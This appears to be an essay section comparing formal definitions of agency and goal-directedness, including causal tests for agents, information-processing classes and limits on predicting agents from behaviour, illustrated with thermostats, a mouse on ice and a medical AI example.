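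A goal-directedness score can be objective even though it describes the relation between a system and the framework we use to model it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from this relation that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, but anyone who uses MacDermott and colleagues' definition will calculate 0.19 for the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. The objections do show that the score belongs to a system together with a stated goal and a choice of variables. A goal-based account of agency needs a verdict on the system alone, so it also has to specify which goals and variables count. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that such measures can be useful in practice if people state these assumptions.

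The same holds for the test in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which gives a yes or no instead of a score. The test takes a physical system and a stated decision problem, and checks whether the system's internal states could serve as beliefs about the problem and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs.

### Systems that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adopt a different policy if their actions had different effects. We can apply this definition without knowing a system's goal in advance. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

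They illustrate the definition with a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and tries to move left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, with probability 0.3. If experimenters instead usually put the cheese on the left and let the mouse learn this over many trials, it will start heading left. It would also start heading left if the cheese was still usually on the right but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

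We can also discover which outcome matters to the mouse for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. On this account, an outcome is a goal if the system still adapts to changes in how that outcome comes about, even when the outcome has no further effects. This gives us a way to locate a goal on the causal chain, which most of the other approaches lacked.

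But it works only for systems that adapt, and an ordinary thermostat keeps the same policy when somebody replaces its heater with a cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Their argument does not assume that its goal is unsettled, so they would reach the same conclusion if it had a definite goal.

They add that if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. The thermostat *together with the process that created it* is therefore an agent. But this larger system's goal seems to be the manufacturer's. If warm rooms no longer made people comfortable, the manufacturer would stop caring how heaters warm rooms, and if comfort no longer sold thermostats, it might stop caring about comfort. A coat peg and its designers would pass the same test, so passing it does not show that regulators are special.

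The goal that the test identifies depends on the variables we include. If we leave out the real goal, the test instead identifies the variables that lead directly to it. For example, it identifies sales as the goal if the model includes sales, but the room's temperature if the model stops there. Kenton and colleagues also call the choice of variables a frame, but in their account we can say how the result changes when we remove a variable. This is closer to the conversion rules of physics than anything in Abel and colleagues' account, although it covers only one of the four choices in that account.

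MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition relies on an unexplained distinction between what happens on one occasion and the mechanisms that govern what happens in general. We can describe a mouse with or without separate variables for the mechanisms, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds an agent only in the description that includes them. The objection also applies to a slightly more sophisticated thermostat, which swaps its two outputs if the room gets colder when the heater should be on. We could say that it adapts its policy to the new wiring, or that it follows a single fixed policy that takes the last hour's readings into account. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining repeated trials and defining the policy as whatever the system settles into once it has had time to learn. This is reasonable, but it requires choosing how long a trial lasts.

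Perhaps we shouldn't expect a sharp line between agents and non-agents. In an essay for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat agency as varying by degree along several dimensions, including how many options a system has, how well it adapts and how coherently it pursues a goal. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. They also say that the Go program AlphaGo is more coherent than people but has far fewer options, so the dimensions need not produce a single ranking.

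### Criteria that leave goals out

Kagan and colleagues propose a condition for agency that does not mention goals. They divide systems into three classes by how they process information. Let *I* be a system's input, *R* its response and ε random error. In Class I, the response depends directly on the present input, apart from a factor α that may vary but does not depend on the input:

*R*(*t*) = α(*t*)*I*(*t*) + ε(*t*)

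Class II systems can have memory, but they transform their input by a fixed rule *T*:

*R*(*t*) = *T*[*I*(*t*)] + ε(*t*)

In Class III, the rule itself changes in light of the system's earlier responses:

*R*ₜ = *T*ₜ[*I*ₜ] + εₜ, with *T*ₜ₊₁ = *G*(*T*ₜ, *R*ₜ)

They argue that only systems in Class III can be agents, though not all of them are. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I, but they also list "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, even though "bang-bang" is an engineering term for on/off control. Class II seems right for a thermostat with two thresholds, which needs one bit of memory. The "thermostat" in their simulation is odder still, since it switches at regular intervals whatever its input. Thermostats still don't count as agents on their account, because neither Class I nor Class II systems can be agents.

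Their example of a Class III system is an electronic component that remembers past voltages and slowly adjusts its own sensitivity. When they plot its response to a regular signal, the curve drifts over time, while the curve for a similar component without the adjustment keeps retracing the same loop. This difference is measurable, but the adaptive component also follows fixed equations, which determine how its sensitivity changes. If we count the sensitivity as part of the component's state rather than its rule, the component moves down to Class II. Kagan and colleagues rejected frames because they wanted agency to be an objective feature of a system, but their own classes seem to depend on such a choice. They could reply that rules change more slowly than states, but speed is a matter of degree.

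Even a sound version of this condition would not replace goals, because it is necessary for agency but not sufficient. Other proposals reintroduce goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton and colleagues' definition under the name "functional agency", but one of its three conditions for functional agency is that the system can generate actions towards a given objective.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) distinguishes four levels of agency, from lowest to highest: pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and "agent determinism", which is meant to explain how an agent initiates its own actions. A thermostat reaches the lowest level at most. Even the second level requires fairly definite goals, because we cannot tell whether a system has switched goals unless we can say what they were. For example, if a thermostat's clock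 raises its setting at six in the morning, we could say either that its goal changed or that it kept the same goal of following a schedule.

### What an ascription of agency is for

How definite an agent's goal must be may depend on why we call it an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) denies that there is a single correct notion of agency and allows that different fields may need different ones. An engineer who tells an apprentice that the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 °C is describing a feedback loop in a convenient way. The description would fit the thermostat's bimetallic strip just as well, but that does no harm.

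The details of a goal matter more to somebody who grants permissions to software. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* points out that being able to send emails or spend money does not authorise an agent to do so for every goal. To permit these actions for some goals and forbid them for others, we have to say what the goals are. If a goal is only partly specified, it may be unclear whether an action is permitted.

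An unsettled goal can cause the most trouble when we use it to make predictions. Shimi, Campolo and Collman quote Rohin Shah's example of playing chess against Magnus Carlsen. Shah could not predict Carlsen's moves, but could predict that Carlsen would win. Knowing what a system is trying to do can help us predict outcomes in situations that nobody has seen before, provided that we have the right goal.

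Even knowing the goal may not be enough. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, consider a system that has learnt exactly what its actions do in familiar conditions and always takes the action it expects to work best. In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B, and has the goal of good outcomes for its patients. They construct two models of the world that it might have learnt. The models agree about everything that has happened so far, but they disagree about patients who also take a new drug that fixes their blood pressure at a healthy level. These are the rates of good outcomes that their equations imply:

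| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, the other model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who knows the AI's goal but has seen it only in familiar conditions can't tell which treatment it will choose for patients on the new drug.

Bellot and colleagues also prove when such an observer can rule out an action. In the simplest case, the AI will certainly not choose A if the share of all patients who already had healthy blood pressure and did well on B, plus the share who had it and did badly on A, is more than one. In the example, the shares are 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6, so the observer can rule out nothing. If healthy blood pressure had been more common and the shares had been 0.7 and 0.6, they would have added up to 1.3, and the observer could have ruled out A. The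 observer can make a firm prediction about the new condition only if it was already common enough in the old data.

The theorem assumes a system with a model of the world, which a thermostat lacks, but the practical lesson still applies. We can leave open whether a thermostat aims at exactly 20 °C or at the band around it, because those goals never lead to different predictions. But if something heats only the thermostat's bimetallic strip, we may fail to predict what it does unless we have settled whether it aims at a warm room or a warm strip.
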